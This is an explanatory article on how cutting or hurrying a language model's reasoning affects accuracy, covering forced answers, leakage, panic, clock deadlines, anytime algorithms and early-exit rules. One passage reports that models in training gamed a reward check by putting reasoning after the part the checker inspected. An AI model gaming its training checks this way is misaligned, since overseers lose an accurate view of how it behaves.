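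Relative caps may explain part of Grok's success too. A model that normally reasons several times longer than it needs to can lose most of its trace and still reach the answer. Without the token counts, we cannot tell whether Grok copes better with interruption or had more tokens to spare.

The biggest gap in the evidence is that Su and colleagues do not report how often responses broke off before giving an answer. Such responses would have counted as wrong, because a final answer had to match the reference exactly to be correct. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek both scored zero with a tenth of their usual reasoning length, as they would if they never reached an answer. The published scores do not distinguish between a model that was misled into wrong answers and one that ran out of tokens before answering.

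Another result from the same experiment also seems to depend on whether the reasoning finished. When limited to 30 per cent of its usual reasoning length, Gemini 3 Flash solved 43 per cent of the problems when it reasoned in program code and none when it reasoned in plain-language comments. Su and colleagues propose that unfinished code still conveys the method. But they got the answers in the code condition by running the program, and a program that breaks off midway usually won't run. The correct answers more likely came from programs short enough to fit within the limit.

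### Seven models that always had room to answer

Whether partial reasoning helps is best tested when the model can always give an answer. Wang, Xue and colleagues ran such an experiment in autumn 2026 with seven recent models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-OSS 120B (*Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget*, 2026). They saved the reasoning traces from 15,377 full runs on five multiple-choice tests of medicine, science and other academic subjects, then cut the traces at fixed points. In a separate request, they gave each partial trace to the same model and had it choose an answer, with no room in the reply for further reasoning. If a trace had finished within the budget, they kept its original answer.

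They also gave the partial traces to two other models. Jev, from TypeSafe AI, is a decision model, which scores a fixed list of options without writing text. GPT-6 Luna is a language model from OpenAI, run with reasoning off. Both received the question, the options and roughly the last 1,000 tokens before the cut. The table gives average accuracy.

| Token budget | Forced answer from the same model | Jev | GPT-6 Luna |
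|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (question only) | 53.4% | 68.0% | 55.2% |
| 500 | 65.5% | 73.9% | 67.0% |
| 1,500 | 71.7% | 75.8% | 72.5% |
| 4,000 | 75.0% | 76.5% | 74.3% |
| 16,000 | 76.8% | 77.0% | 76.1% |

Full runs scored 76.9 per cent. Even 500 tokens of reasoning raised accuracy by 12 points compared with no reasoning, and answers forced at about 16,000 tokens were as accurate as those from full runs. With a budget of 1,500 tokens, the models scored about 5 points lower than in full runs, at 38 per cent of the cost.

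These averages overstate the value of cut-off traces, since they include every trace that finished within the budget. At 1,500 tokens, the limit cut off 42 per cent of runs, and forced answers on those were right 56.4 per cent of the time. Without reasoning, the models' accuracy across all questions was 53.4 per cent. Wang and colleagues do not give that figure for the cut-off questions alone, but it was probably lower, because harder questions tend to produce longer traces. Partial reasoning therefore seems to have helped by at least 3 percentage points, and perhaps by much more.

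Forced answers lost the most accuracy on hard questions. On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions with official difficulty levels, forced answers at 1,500 tokens were 1.6 points less accurate than full runs on easy questions (67.5 against 69.1 per cent) and 15.6 points less accurate on hard ones (45.4 against 61.0 per cent). The loss on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, was about as large as on SuperGPQA's hard questions. It was only 1 point on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions that the models mostly answered within the budget.

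Jev's results show that a reader can answer better from a cut-off trace than the model that wrote it. On questions where the limit cut off the reasoning at 1,500 tokens, Jev's answers were 8.6 points more accurate than the forced answers. The lead was about as large when Jev and the models read only the last 1,000 tokens, so the difference in input doesn't explain it. Much of it may reflect Jev's own ability to answer these questions, since it scored 68.0 per cent from the question alone. GPT-6 Luna started roughly level with the seven models and ended less than a point ahead of them at 1,500 tokens.

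The method of forcing an answer may also matter. For two of the seven models, Wang and colleagues closed the trace and began the answer with "Answer:". For the other five, they sent the partial trace back in a new message and asked for a decision. Jev led by 7.2 points in the first group and 2.9 in the second. The groups contain different models, so the prompts may not explain the difference, but some of the apparent harm from cutting off reasoning could come from a poor method of forcing the answer.

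### When a partial trace spoils an answer

An average gain can include many individual losses. Wang and colleagues counted how often a trace made an answer better or worse than the answer from the question alone. Their counts are for the separate readers, so they are only a rough guide to the forced answers of the models that wrote the traces. The percentages below are shares of all answers.

| Reader | Part of the trace completed | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled |
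|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 10% | 6.2% | 3.7% |
| Jev | 50% | 12.0% | 4.9% |
| Jev | 100% | 14.4% | 5.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 10% | 10.2% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 50% | 17.5% | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 100% | 24.2% | 5.1% |

Reading the first tenth of a trace corrected only about one and a half times as many answers as it made wrong. GPT-6 Luna answered 56.5 per cent of the questions correctly without a trace, and reading the first tenth of one made it get about one in eight of those questions wrong. By the halfway point, traces corrected more than twice as many answers as they made wrong for both readers.

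Complete traces also spoiled about 5 per cent of answers, because models sometimes finish their reasoning and reach the wrong conclusion. Jev lost fewer right answers to the earliest fragments than to complete traces, while Luna lost somewhat more. If unfinished reasoning were especially misleading, as Su and colleagues propose, both readers should have lost clearly more right answers to the fragments. The main weakness of early fragments is that they correct few wrong answers.

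The value of an early fragment also depended on the subject. The first tenth of a trace lowered Jev's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond by 0.4 points, and the complete trace raised it by 10.9. On MedXpertQA, a harder medical test, the first tenth added 8.6 points.

### Why the results differ

Partial reasoning was much worse than none in two of the three main experiments and clearly better in the third. Much of the difference comes from whether the model had room for an answer. Qwen3-8B had to fit its reasoning trace and its answer under one cap, and the models that Su and colleagues tested apparently did too. The seven models in the third experiment always got a separate request for their answer. When Qwen3-8B also had a separate answer budget, it recovered about 70 per cent of its loss on GSM8K at 256 tokens.

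"No reasoning" also means different things in different experiments. Qwen3-8B could write a short solution, and it solved 93 per cent of grade-school problems that way. The models that Wang and colleagues tested could give only an option and a confidence figure, and scored 23.5 points below their full runs. A partial trace looks useful compared with a bare guess, but much less useful compared with a complete short solution. None of the three experiments compares all of these options on the same hard questions: a bare answer, a short solution, and a cut-off trace with enough room afterwards to finish the working.

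Until someone does, developers can measure, on their own tasks, the accuracy without reasoning, the share of traces that finish under the cap, and the accuracy of finished and of cut-off responses. A small sample can be enough. Nie and colleagues drew 20 random samples of 50 GSM8K problems each and used them to predict accuracy at several budgets, with a typical error of about 3.5 points.

The shop's agent decided 91 of 100 disputes correctly with a cap of 2,000 reasoning tokens, so turning reasoning off for every dispute would help only if the agent then got more than 91 right. The shop could instead keep the 90 decisions that came from finished traces and rerun only the other 10 disputes with reasoning off. The forced answers were right in only 4 of those 10 cases, so the rerun would need at least 5 correct decisions to do better.

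## What do models do when they are interrupted or told to hurry?

When software cuts off a model's reasoning and forces an answer, many models carry on reasoning inside the answer. Wu and colleagues call this leakage, and it uses up the time that the limit was meant to save. They also describe panic, in which a model drops its reasoning almost as soon as a user asks it to hurry, which lowers accuracy on hard problems.

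### How the interruption study worked

Wu and colleagues released their study in October 2025 and presented it at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They cut each model's full traces at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent of their length, then either forced an answer or inserted a request to speed up.

The main results come from the open models Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral Small 1.2. Further tests covered GPT-OSS-120B, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano, larger and smaller versions of Qwen3, and two distilled versions of DeepSeek R1. The mathematics problems came from GSM8K, MATH-500 and the 2024 and 2025 AIME, with 16 runs of each AIME problem to reduce noise. The programming problems came from LiveCodeBench, a collection of competition tasks.

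The wording of the hurry request matters for the results. The initial instructions told the model that the user might interrupt, and that it should then answer as soon as possible. The interruption was a passage in the model's own voice, placed in the middle of its reasoning trace. It mentioned a request from the user and ended with "I will complete my reasoning promptly and deliver the solution without delay."

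Each test was a single question with one interruption and no tools, so the study provides little direct evidence about agents. It also provides little evidence about closed models. As a substitute for interrupting internal reasoning, Wu and colleagues switched it off in OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Mini and had the model write its working in a labelled part of its answer, which they could interrupt. The model showed both leakage and panic, but it performed far below its normal level in this setup.

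When the software forced an answer, later cuts generally gave better accuracy. The models behaved almost like anytime algorithms, which can stop at any moment and return a result that tends to improve with time. But the effect of cutting differed between problems. Wu and colleagues grouped the AIME problems by the length of the uninterrupted trace. For the three main models, cutting made almost no difference to accuracy on the problems with the shortest traces and lowered it most in the middle groups. On the problems with the longest traces, the models were usually wrong even without an interruption, so they had little accuracy to lose.

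Where the reasoning was cut off mattered less. Qwen3-8B did about as well on mathematics when cut off in the middle of a thought as at the end of a paragraph. Letting a model finish its sentence, as NVIDIA's software does, may therefore make the trace tidier without making the answer more accurate.

### Reasoning that continues inside the answer

When models were forced to answer early on AIME and LiveCodeBench, their answers were sometimes ten times as long as those they gave after a full reasoning trace. In one programming example, the answer begins as an ordinary program about roads in a network, then turns into a long series of comments. In them, the model proposes a condition, tries it on the sample input, rejects it and writes that it is stuck. More code follows at the end. Comments have no effect when the program runs, so the model can use them to reason within the required format.

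Wu and colleagues tried to prevent models from reasoning in the answer after their reasoning was cut short. They started the answer for the model, with an opened answer box in mathematics or a code block in programming. The mathematics answers became shorter but less accurate, so some of the accuracy that models retain after an early cut must come from reasoning in the answer. In programming, starting the answer made little difference because the model could still reason in comments.

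The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, often leaked even when it had to answer immediately. In one case, asked to work out a woman's age, it put 12 in the answer box, then wrote a step-by-step explanation, arrived at 24 and put that in a second box. Software would get 12 or 24 depending on whether it takes the first answer or the last. The online shop could have the same problem if its program issues a refund as soon as it finds the word "approve", because the agent might not get to the customer's signature until two paragraphs later.

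Leakage also distorts published graphs of accuracy against reasoning tokens. If b is the number of tokens in the trace and ℓ(b) the length of the answer that follows, the model actually generates

C(b) = b + ℓ(b)

Many graphs show only b, on the assumption that answers are short and about equally long at every budget. Suppose a model normally writes a 10,000-token trace and a 600-token answer. If the software cuts the trace at 3,000 tokens and the answer grows to 6,000, the graph shows a reduction of 70 per cent, but the total falls only from 10,600 tokens to 9,000, or by 15 per cent. Part of the accuracy plotted at 3,000 tokens of reasoning comes from the 6,000 tokens in the answer. Tests that leave no room for reasoning in the reply, such as the seven-model comparison on multiple-choice questions, avoid this error.

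How often models leak depends on the model, the task and how researchers count leaks. Qwen3-8B hardly leaked in the GSM8K experiment by Nie and colleagues. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models for leakage after forced stops. It counted answers as leaking if they contained words such as "wait", "hmm" or "actually", or if the markers around a reasoning trace reappeared in them. By this measure, after early stops, leakage occurred in nearly half of Qwen3.5-4B's answers, about a fifth of those from Google's Gemma 4 E4B and almost none of those from GPT-OSS-20B.

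The result for GPT-OSS-20B seems to conflict with Wu and colleagues' finding that this model leaked more than its larger version, but Wu and colleagues measured length, and a model can write a long, orderly solution without a single "wait". Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that marker words can misidentify continued reasoning. Counting these words is better for finding hesitation that a customer would notice, while measuring length is better for estimating cost. Allowing more reasoning before the stop did not reliably help either, since Qwen3.5-4B's leakage rose again at late stops.

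Models also reason in their answers when nobody has interrupted them. *Thinking Inertia* (Lei, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with reasoning switched off or, where that was impossible, reduced. Another model judged whether the text around each answer contained a step of inference rather than a restatement or a stock phrase. With its reasoning mode off, DeepSeek-V4-Flash included such a step in 99.9 per cent of its responses to open-ended questions.

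Across the five models whose reasoning could be switched off completely, a strict instruction to give only the answer raised the share of bare answers to open-ended questions from near zero to roughly 40 per cent, but average accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points. Accuracy stayed fairly stable on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. A shop that needs only "refund" or "no refund" may therefore lose less accuracy from a strict format than one that needs a calculated amount, although a refund decision based on several documents is harder than most yes-or-no test questions.

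Training may encourage models to reason in their answers even in no-reasoning mode. *Thinking Leakage* (Gan et al., 2026) found that models in training could earn a higher reward for no-reasoning responses while still doing this. The training software checked how the response began, and the model could put its reasoning after that point. Some developers now cap the length of no-reasoning responses during training.

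### Panic after a request to hurry

When told to speed up, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B generally wrote less, while Magistral changed little. On the easier mathematics tests, accuracy stayed close to that of full reasoning. On AIME and LiveCodeBench, some models abandoned their reasoning within a few tokens, and accuracy fell by up to 30 per cent.

Wu and colleagues count a run as panic if the model closes its trace after using less than 1 per cent of the context it has left. With 30,000 tokens left, the limit would be 300. This rule does not account for how much reasoning the problem still needed, so it could also count a model that was about to finish anyway. Varying the threshold between 0.5 and 2 per cent barely changed the rates, which suggests that most of these models stopped almost immediately. People who labelled 50 runs by hand agreed with the rule in 90 per cent of cases.

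The table shows how often GPT-OSS-20B, which panicked most among the three main models, met the 1 per cent definition.

| Point at which the request arrived | AIME | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the trace | 27.2% | 5.0% |
| 30% | 30.5% | 8.3% |
| 50% | 18.8% | 7.1% |
| 70% | 11.1% | 6.0% |
| 90% | 4.6% | 4.9% |

On AIME, panic was most common when much of the reasoning remained, which is also when stopping is likely to do the most harm. When the request to hurry came 90 per cent of the way through the trace, some models wrote more than they would have without it, because they spent tokens responding to it when they had nearly finished.

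Wu and colleagues found that panic accounted for over 90 per cent of the new errors when the interruption came 30 per cent of the way through the trace. For GPT-OSS and Qwen3 on the harder tasks, they attribute up to 80 per cent of the performance loss to panic. New errors and lost performance are different quantities, since a hurried model can also solve some problems it would otherwise have missed. The study does not reconcile the two figures, but by either one panic is the main cause of the loss.

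Their example of panic shows that a model can have all the facts it needs and still fail. A player picks four numbers from one to ten, and a lottery then draws four. The task is to find the probability that the player matched all four, given that at least two matched. GPT-OSS had already worked out that 115 of the 210 possible draws match at least two numbers. Only one draw matches all four, so the correct answer is 1/115. After the request to hurry, the model wrote, correctly, that it had everything it needed. It then closed its trace, losing the chance to check its arithmetic, and in the answer it divided 1/210 by 115/210 and got 1/105.

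Larger models were no safer than smaller ones. GPT-OSS-120B panicked in 52.8 per cent of runs, compared with 30.7 per cent for GPT-OSS-20B, probably on the AIME test with an early interruption. When told to hurry, the 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 shortened its reasoning more faithfully than the 8-billion-parameter version, and its accuracy on AIME dropped substantially when the request came early. Size made no clear difference among the Qwen3 models.

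These results suggest that some panic occurs because models follow the inserted passage literally. The passage includes a promise to answer "without delay", which a model can keep by stopping at once. A user who says "hurry" usually wants the model to skip repeated checks but still finish the essential steps, and the passage does not make this clear. A request such as "finish reading the tracking record, then decide" might work better for the shop's agent. Wu and colleagues tested alternative wording only for interruptions that changed the problem, so the effect of wording on panic is still unknown.

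Chain of Draft, a prompting method that keeps each reasoning step very short, did not solve either problem when Wu and colleagues tested it on Qwen3-8B. When the model was forced to answer at the 30 per cent point, its answers were still 1.38 times their normal length on AIME and 6.27 times on LiveCodeBench. When it was told to hurry at the same point on AIME, panic occurred in 13.1 per cent of runs, compared with 3.8 per cent in its usual style, and accuracy fell by more.

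### Urgency from the start

Asking for speed before the model begins seems to do less harm than asking partway through. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) found that models could shorten their responses without losing accuracy when users expressed urgency in the question. A model that knows about the urgency from the start can choose a shorter method before it has begun a long one. The two studies used different models and questions, so timing may not be the only reason for the difference.

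An experiment on chemical reactions also found a small effect. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) compared prompted and unprompted answers from a specialised model at three stages of its training, on 5,000 reactions with eight answers to each. Telling the model to commit to its first answer lowered accuracy by 1.03, 0.82 and 0.49 percentage points, from baselines between 29 and 41 per cent. The smallest loss was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Asking the model to think more did not help either. The model seemed to do best with the amount of reasoning it had learned in training.

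### Deadlines on a clock

Real deadlines usually come in seconds or minutes, and a model has to relate that time to the text it is writing. *Late but Valuable* (Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez, 2026) tested this with simulated laboratory decisions. Claude Haiku 5.5 had to accept or reject a sample, and the software rejected it if the answer came late. Accepting a good sample earned one point, and accepting a bad one lost a point.

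In their main test, the prompt allowed 60 seconds, and the researchers later applied a deadline of 2.1 seconds to the recorded answers. With reasoning enabled, 45 per cent of the answers would have arrived in time. These gained an average of 0.05 points over automatic rejection, while the late ones would have gained 0.25. Of the answers that met the deadline, 96 per cent had used no reasoning tokens at all. A developer who multiplied the share of punctual answers by the average value of all answers would expect

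0.4525 × 0.1605 = 0.073

points per decision. The deadline let through only

0.4525 × 0.0509 = 0.023

because it removed the more valuable answers. Harder decisions may have produced both the longer reasoning and the larger gains, so the comparison doesn't show that reasoning caused the whole difference.

Haiku and Claude Opus 5.5 showed no clear sign of adapting when they were told the true deadline. In a separate check, Barazandeh and colleagues compared prompts that gave the actual deadline with prompts that allowed 60 seconds, and the estimated value of the punctual answers changed by at most 0.02 points. A useful effect remains possible, because the 95 per cent intervals reached 0.048, about the average gain from a punctual answer in the main test.

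Even a model that tried to adapt would have trouble converting seconds into tokens, because its speed depends on how busy its server is, which it can't learn from the question. Barazandeh and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on a single graphics processor with a deadline of 45 seconds. The model had time for roughly 1,500 tokens with 8 simultaneous requests but about 600 with 56, and the share of reasoned answers that arrived on time fell from 79.2 to 1.4 per cent.

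In longer exchanges, models can fail to act on a deadline they know about. Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026), in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, had two copies of GPT-5.1 negotiate a job offer within four to six minutes. A simulated clock advanced after each message by the time a person would take to say it. When the agents learned only the total time at the start, they reached agreement in 12 of 300 negotiations. When every message also stated the remaining time, they reached agreement in 97. With a limit of five to nine turns instead of a clock, they reached agreement 98 to 100 per cent of the time, so they knew how to negotiate.

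The remaining-time updates hardly changed the agents' offers or the total length of their conversations, but they made agents much more willing to accept an offer. In follow-up tests, repeating the original time limit did not reliably produce the same benefit, and telling agents to keep track of time themselves helped some models and hurt others. Sehgal and colleagues also found that a verbal sign of urgency could work better than a number. A clear prompt to act can therefore be useful in a negotiation, where an agent already has a decent offer, even though a similar prompt causes panic during a mathematical proof.

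Agents with access to a clock do better, but models differ widely. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents to work on 222 tasks for a stated period, from about a minute to 60 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished within 5 per cent of the requested time in 63 per cent of runs, compared with 39 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 4 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Fable usually overran the shortest requests and stopped early on the longest. When the requested time on the same task rose sixteenfold, Fable worked 1.9 times as long and Astra 12.1 times as long.

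Agents that finished on time had not always spent that time on useful work. Of 158 Astra runs that the researchers could classify, 14 ended with the agent putting itself to sleep after it appeared to have finished. On nearly two thirds of tasks, each agent scored the same at the shortest and longest requested times. Shorter requests did lower scores on some tasks. On one computer-use task, Fable scored 36 per cent when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100 per cent when asked to work for an hour.

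The agents seem to judge elapsed time more from external clues than from any internal sense of it. After finishing a task, Sol estimated how long it had taken to within a typical factor of 1.07 when its record contained timestamps and similar clues, but only to within a factor of 5.4 when it didn't. Forecasts are also poor. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) found that models overestimated the duration of their own tasks by a factor of four to seven. The newer agents in *AgentTime* were off by typical factors of 2.6 to 3.8, again mostly by overestimating.

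Models can also calculate elapsed time correctly and still miss a safety problem that depends on it. *Before You Continue* (2026) tested whether 13 conversational models detected such problems. When asked directly, the models calculated the elapsed time correctly in 92.4 per cent of cases. But in one set of scenarios, models that had calculated it correctly still missed the safety problem in 62 per cent of cases.

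An agent can also miss a deadline before it first checks the clock. In one of the runs by Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, Fable had 75 seconds to work on a difficult question. It reasoned for ten minutes before checking the clock to pace itself, and answered after 15 minutes. It had counted the 75 seconds from that first check.

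## When has a model reasoned enough to act?

A model has reasoned enough when the likely improvement from further reasoning no longer justifies the extra time and computation. Computer scientists worked out this rule in the late 1980s for robots and game-playing programs. The improvement is hard to estimate in advance. Early-exit methods estimate it from the model's provisional answers and stop the reasoning when a signal suggests that the answer is settled. In recent tests, they shortened reasoning somewhat more than a well-chosen fixed cap did, with some loss of accuracy. Their signals can also be strong before the model has reached the fact that matters.

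### Algorithms that can stop at any time

Dean and Boddy (1988), in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, considered a robot that has to classify objects on a conveyor belt before they reach the end. The objects appear from behind a partition at irregular intervals, and the time available for each one varies. The longer the robot analyses an image, the more likely it is to be right. A program that returns nothing until a fixed time has passed suits this job badly, so Dean and Boddy proposed anytime algorithms. The robot can suspend and resume such an algorithm with little overhead, the algorithm returns some answer whenever it stops, and its answers improve with time in a well-behaved way.

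A performance profile describes that improvement as a function Q(t), the quality of the answer after t units of computation. Dean and Boddy distinguish several shapes. With one-shot improvement, Q is zero up to some time τ and constant afterwards. With diminishing returns, Q keeps rising, but each extra unit of time adds no more than the one before.

For reasoning models, average accuracy usually rises with diminishing returns as reasoning gets longer, even though accuracy on a single question can look more like a single jump at some point τ. A developer can therefore use the average curve to decide where to put a cap, but not to tell whether a particular trace has passed its τ.

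Profiles also help when several tasks compete for the same time. If each has diminishing returns, Dean and Boddy give the next slice of time to the task whose profile is steepest at that moment. A shop with ten open disputes and one token budget could divide its tokens the same way. Agents face a harder version of this problem, in which the output of one step feeds the next. Zilberstein's *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (1996) surveys ways to control systems built from several anytime algorithms.

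### The value of further computation

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald treated each piece of computation as an action with a price. Russell (2013), in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, gives the resulting procedure for a game-playing program:

1. Keep taking the computation with the highest expected net value, meaning benefit minus cost, until none has a positive value.
2. Make the move that then looks best.

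A computation has value only if it could change the move. Let α be the value of the current best move, and suppose the program is considering a closer look at a different one. If p(x) is the probability density of that move's value after the closer look, the expected benefit is

∫ p(x) · (x − α) dx, taken over all x above α

Values below α contribute nothing, because the program would keep its current choice. In a small trial on the board game Othello, a program using this procedure won six of eight games against a standard program that searched six moves deep. It examined about 76,000 positions, while its opponent examined 4.6 million.

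The same reasoning gives the online shop a ceiling for its token budget. Suppose the agent, after seeing the photo of the wrong house number, is 90 per cent sure the customer is owed the $180. Certainty would then be worth at most 0.1 × $180 = $18. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) prove in *Selecting Computations* that the best possible procedure does, on average, no more computations than this value divided by the cost of each one. Wang and colleagues list a price of $3.96 per million output tokens for DeepSeek V4 Pro, so $18 would buy about 4.5 million tokens. This is an upper bound, not a recommended budget, but it is far above the shop's cap of 2,000 tokens. The extra 1,000 tokens that would take the agent past the signature cost less than half a cent.

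The ceiling holds only if the agent's confidence is justified. If the agent were 99.99 per cent sure on the same evidence, the calculated value of certainty would be 1.8 cents. An overconfident model therefore misjudges its answer and undervalues further reasoning.

Working out the exact value of a computation can itself take a lot of computation. In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, Russell and Wefald (1989) simplified the problem by valuing each step as if it were the last before the move. They showed that this assumption fails in general, and the refund case illustrates why. Suppose the next entry in the tracking record says that the courier collected the parcel from the wrong house. That entry alone cannot change the decision, because the customer still has no parcel, so a rule that looks one step ahead stops at the photo. It never reaches the following entry,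 which records the delivery and the signature and would reverse the decision.

Hay and colleagues prove that the one-step rule may stop too early but never continues when the best possible procedure would stop.

### Budgets known in advance and sudden interruptions

Contract algorithms must be given a budget before they start, and they may have no result if they are stopped early. Interruptible algorithms can return a result at any moment. A model told to solve a problem within 4,000 tokens works like a contract algorithm, but a model whose reasoning the server may cut off without notice has to be interruptible.

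*Composing Real-Time Systems* (Russell and Zilberstein, 1991) shows how to turn a contract algorithm into an interruptible one. The software runs the contract algorithm with a budget of 1 unit, then 2, 4, 8 and so on. When interrupted, it returns the result of the longest run that has finished.

The worst moment for an interruption is just before a run ends, because the software has paid for that run and gets nothing from it. Suppose the run has length 2ᵏ. The total time spent by its end is

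1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ᵏ = 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1

and the longest run already finished has length 2ᵏ⁻¹. The ratio between them is

(2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1) / 2ᵏ⁻¹ = 4 − 1/2ᵏ⁻¹

which is always below 4. Someone who knew the deadline t from the start could have used all of it on one run. Without that knowledge, the software still has a result from a run of at least t/4. For example, with runs of 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, an interruption just before 15,000 tokens leaves the result of the 4,000-token run.

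Doubling the budget each time works better than growing it faster or more slowly. If each run is r times as long as the previous one, the worst-case ratio approaches r²/(r − 1), which is 4 for r = 2 and 4.5 for both r = 1.5 and r = 3. *Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors* (Bernstein, Perkins and colleagues, 2002) recounts a 1999 proof that no schedule of any kind beats 4 on a single processor. It also shows that the best ratio for m processors is (m + 1)^((m+1)/m) / m, or about 2.6 for two processors and 1.9 for four.

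The guarantee for doubling assumes that a larger budget never makes the answer worse and that the algorithm stays within its budget. Reasoning models sometimes break both assumptions. Doubling also starts every run from scratch, whereas an open model can continue its existing trace. Wu and colleagues found that such models already behave almost like interruptible algorithms. Doubling is more useful with closed models, whose traces a developer can't cut and reuse. A developer facing an unknown deadline could ask for an answer at low effort, then run the question again at higher effort and keep the last answer that arrived.

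### What a longer cap buys

The comparison of seven models with forced answers provides a performance profile, and Wang and colleagues also estimated the cost of each cap as a share of the cost of a full run.

| Token cap | Accuracy of the policy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 71.7% | 38.3% |
| 4,000 | 75.0% | 57.7% |
| 16,000 | 76.8% | 88.3% |

Moving the cap from 1,500 to 4,000 tokens costs 19.4 per cent of a full run and buys 3.3 percentage points of accuracy. Moving it on to 16,000 costs another 30.6 per cent and buys 1.8 points. Let C be the cost of a full run and V the loss from a wrong answer. A longer cap pays for itself if the accuracy gained, multiplied by V, exceeds the extra cost:

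1,500 to 4,000: 0.033 · V > 0.194 · C, so V > 5.9 · C

4,000 to 16,000: 0.018 · V > 0.306 · C, so V > 17 · C

Full runs cost an average of $4.44 per 1,000 questions, so C is about 0.44 cents. On token prices alone, the first step is worth running if a mistake costs more than about 2.6 cents, and the second if it costs more than about 7.5 cents. A wrong $180 refund costs far more than either amount, though a wrong tag on one photo in a large archive might cost less than both.

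Waiting usually costs more than the tokens do. Suppose a full run takes two minutes, an employee paid $30 an hour waits for the result, and the waiting time grows in proportion to the token cost. C is then about $1, and the thresholds rise to about $6 and $17. A mistake that costs $10 would justify a cap of 4,000 tokens but not one of 16,000.

Raising the cap doesn't affect runs that finish within 1,500 tokens. The 42 per cent that were still going account for the whole gain, about 8 points each on average, and use all the extra tokens, so the threshold for V stays the same. The threshold does vary between tasks. A cap of 1,500 tokens did far more harm on GPQA-Diamond than on medical exam questions, so a single cap for both would be too short for one or wasteful for the other.

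### When the facts change during reasoning

So far, delay has only cost money. Dean and Boddy also considered a world that changes while the robot deliberates, so its earlier observations go out of date. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* gives the example of a drone, which gravity keeps pulling down while it plans.

Let q(t) be the probability that the answer is right after t minutes if nothing changes, and s(t) the probability that nothing important has changed by then. If any such change makes the answer wrong, the chance of a right answer is

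q(t) · s(t)

Further reasoning helps only while it raises the model's accuracy by a larger proportion than it lowers the chance that the facts are still the same. Suppose a model is right 75 per cent of the time after one minute and 78 per cent after two, but the facts have a 5 per cent chance of changing each minute. The chance of a right answer is then 0.75 × 0.95, or 71.3 per cent, after one minute and 0.78 × 0.95², or 70.4 per cent, after two. The model should stop after one minute even though its reasoning is still improving.

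Dean and Boddy's robot takes its sensor readings once and extrapolates from them. It has to choose when to take them, because later readings are fresher but leave less time to think. An agent with tools can often check again, so the shop's agent could reopen the tracking record just before paying and reason again only if there is a new entry.

The value of an answer drops all at once at a hard deadline, as in the simulated laboratory decisions that Barazandeh and colleagues published in 2026. An agent facing such a deadline could prepare a quick answer first and replace it only if the longer reasoning finishes in time.

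In the timed negotiations that Sehgal and colleagues published in the same year, agents also had to decide when to stop. Another round of talks might bring a better offer, but it uses up time in which the agents could accept the present one. Each agent therefore needs an up-to-date estimate of what it could lose by waiting, which may be why stating the remaining time in every message led to more agreements.

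### Early exit from a single trace

Early exit tries to decide when to stop each trace separately, instead of applying the same cap to every question. Nguyen and colleagues describe a scheme that covers most early-exit methods. The software checks the trace according to a set rule, such as every few hundred tokens. At each check, it computes a signal from the trace so far, sometimes after asking the model for a provisional answer, and compares the signal with a threshold. If the signal passes, the software ends the trace and the model answers from what it has written. Otherwise, the model continues from the same place.

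In Russell and Wefald's terms, reasoning that won't change the answer has no value, so most signals try to detect whether the answer could still change. *The Zero-Step Thinking* and the work of Wang and colleagues cover four main types:

- **Stability:** the software asks for a provisional answer at successive checks and stops once the answer no longer changes.
- **Confidence:** a method called DEER asks for a trial answer at points where the reasoning changes direction. It takes the highest probability the model assigns at each token of that answer, averages these probabilities and stops if the average is high enough.
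- **Entropy:** the software measures how widely the model's probability is spread over possible answers and stops when the spread is small enough.
- **Internal states:** a small trained network reads the model's internal activations and predicts whether the provisional answer is right.

*The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025) gives the formulas for the last three. None of the four signals measures the harm a mistake or a delay would cause, so the threshold has to account for both. A confidence of 95 per cent may be enough to tag a photo but not to send money. The provisional answers needed for the checks also use tokens without adding anything to the trace.

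### One rule and what it saved

Wang and colleagues tested a rule that combines confidence with stability. It relies on the decision model Jev and works as follows:

1. The reasoning model writes 500 tokens.
2. Jev reads the question, the options and roughly the last 1,000 tokens of the trace, then chooses an option and gives its confidence.
3. If the confidence is high enough and the choice has been stable, the run stops and Jev's choice becomes the answer.
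4. If not, the process returns to step 1, with checks continuing up to 16,000 tokens.
5. If the model finishes its trace before the rule stops it, the model's own answer counts.
6. If the trace reaches the token cap first, Jev chooses the answer.

For each model and test, Wang and colleagues used four fifths of the questions to find the settings that needed the least compute while losing no more than 1 percentage point of accuracy compared with full runs. They measured the result on the remaining fifth and repeated this until each fifth had been held out once. For comparison, they chose a fixed cap the same way, with Jev answering at the cap and no earlier checks.

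| Policy | Cost saved compared with full runs | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap | 63.3% | −0.13 points |
| Cap with confidence and stability checks | 68.8% | −0.42 points |
| Cap with the best of several stopping rules | 71.3% | −0.58 points |

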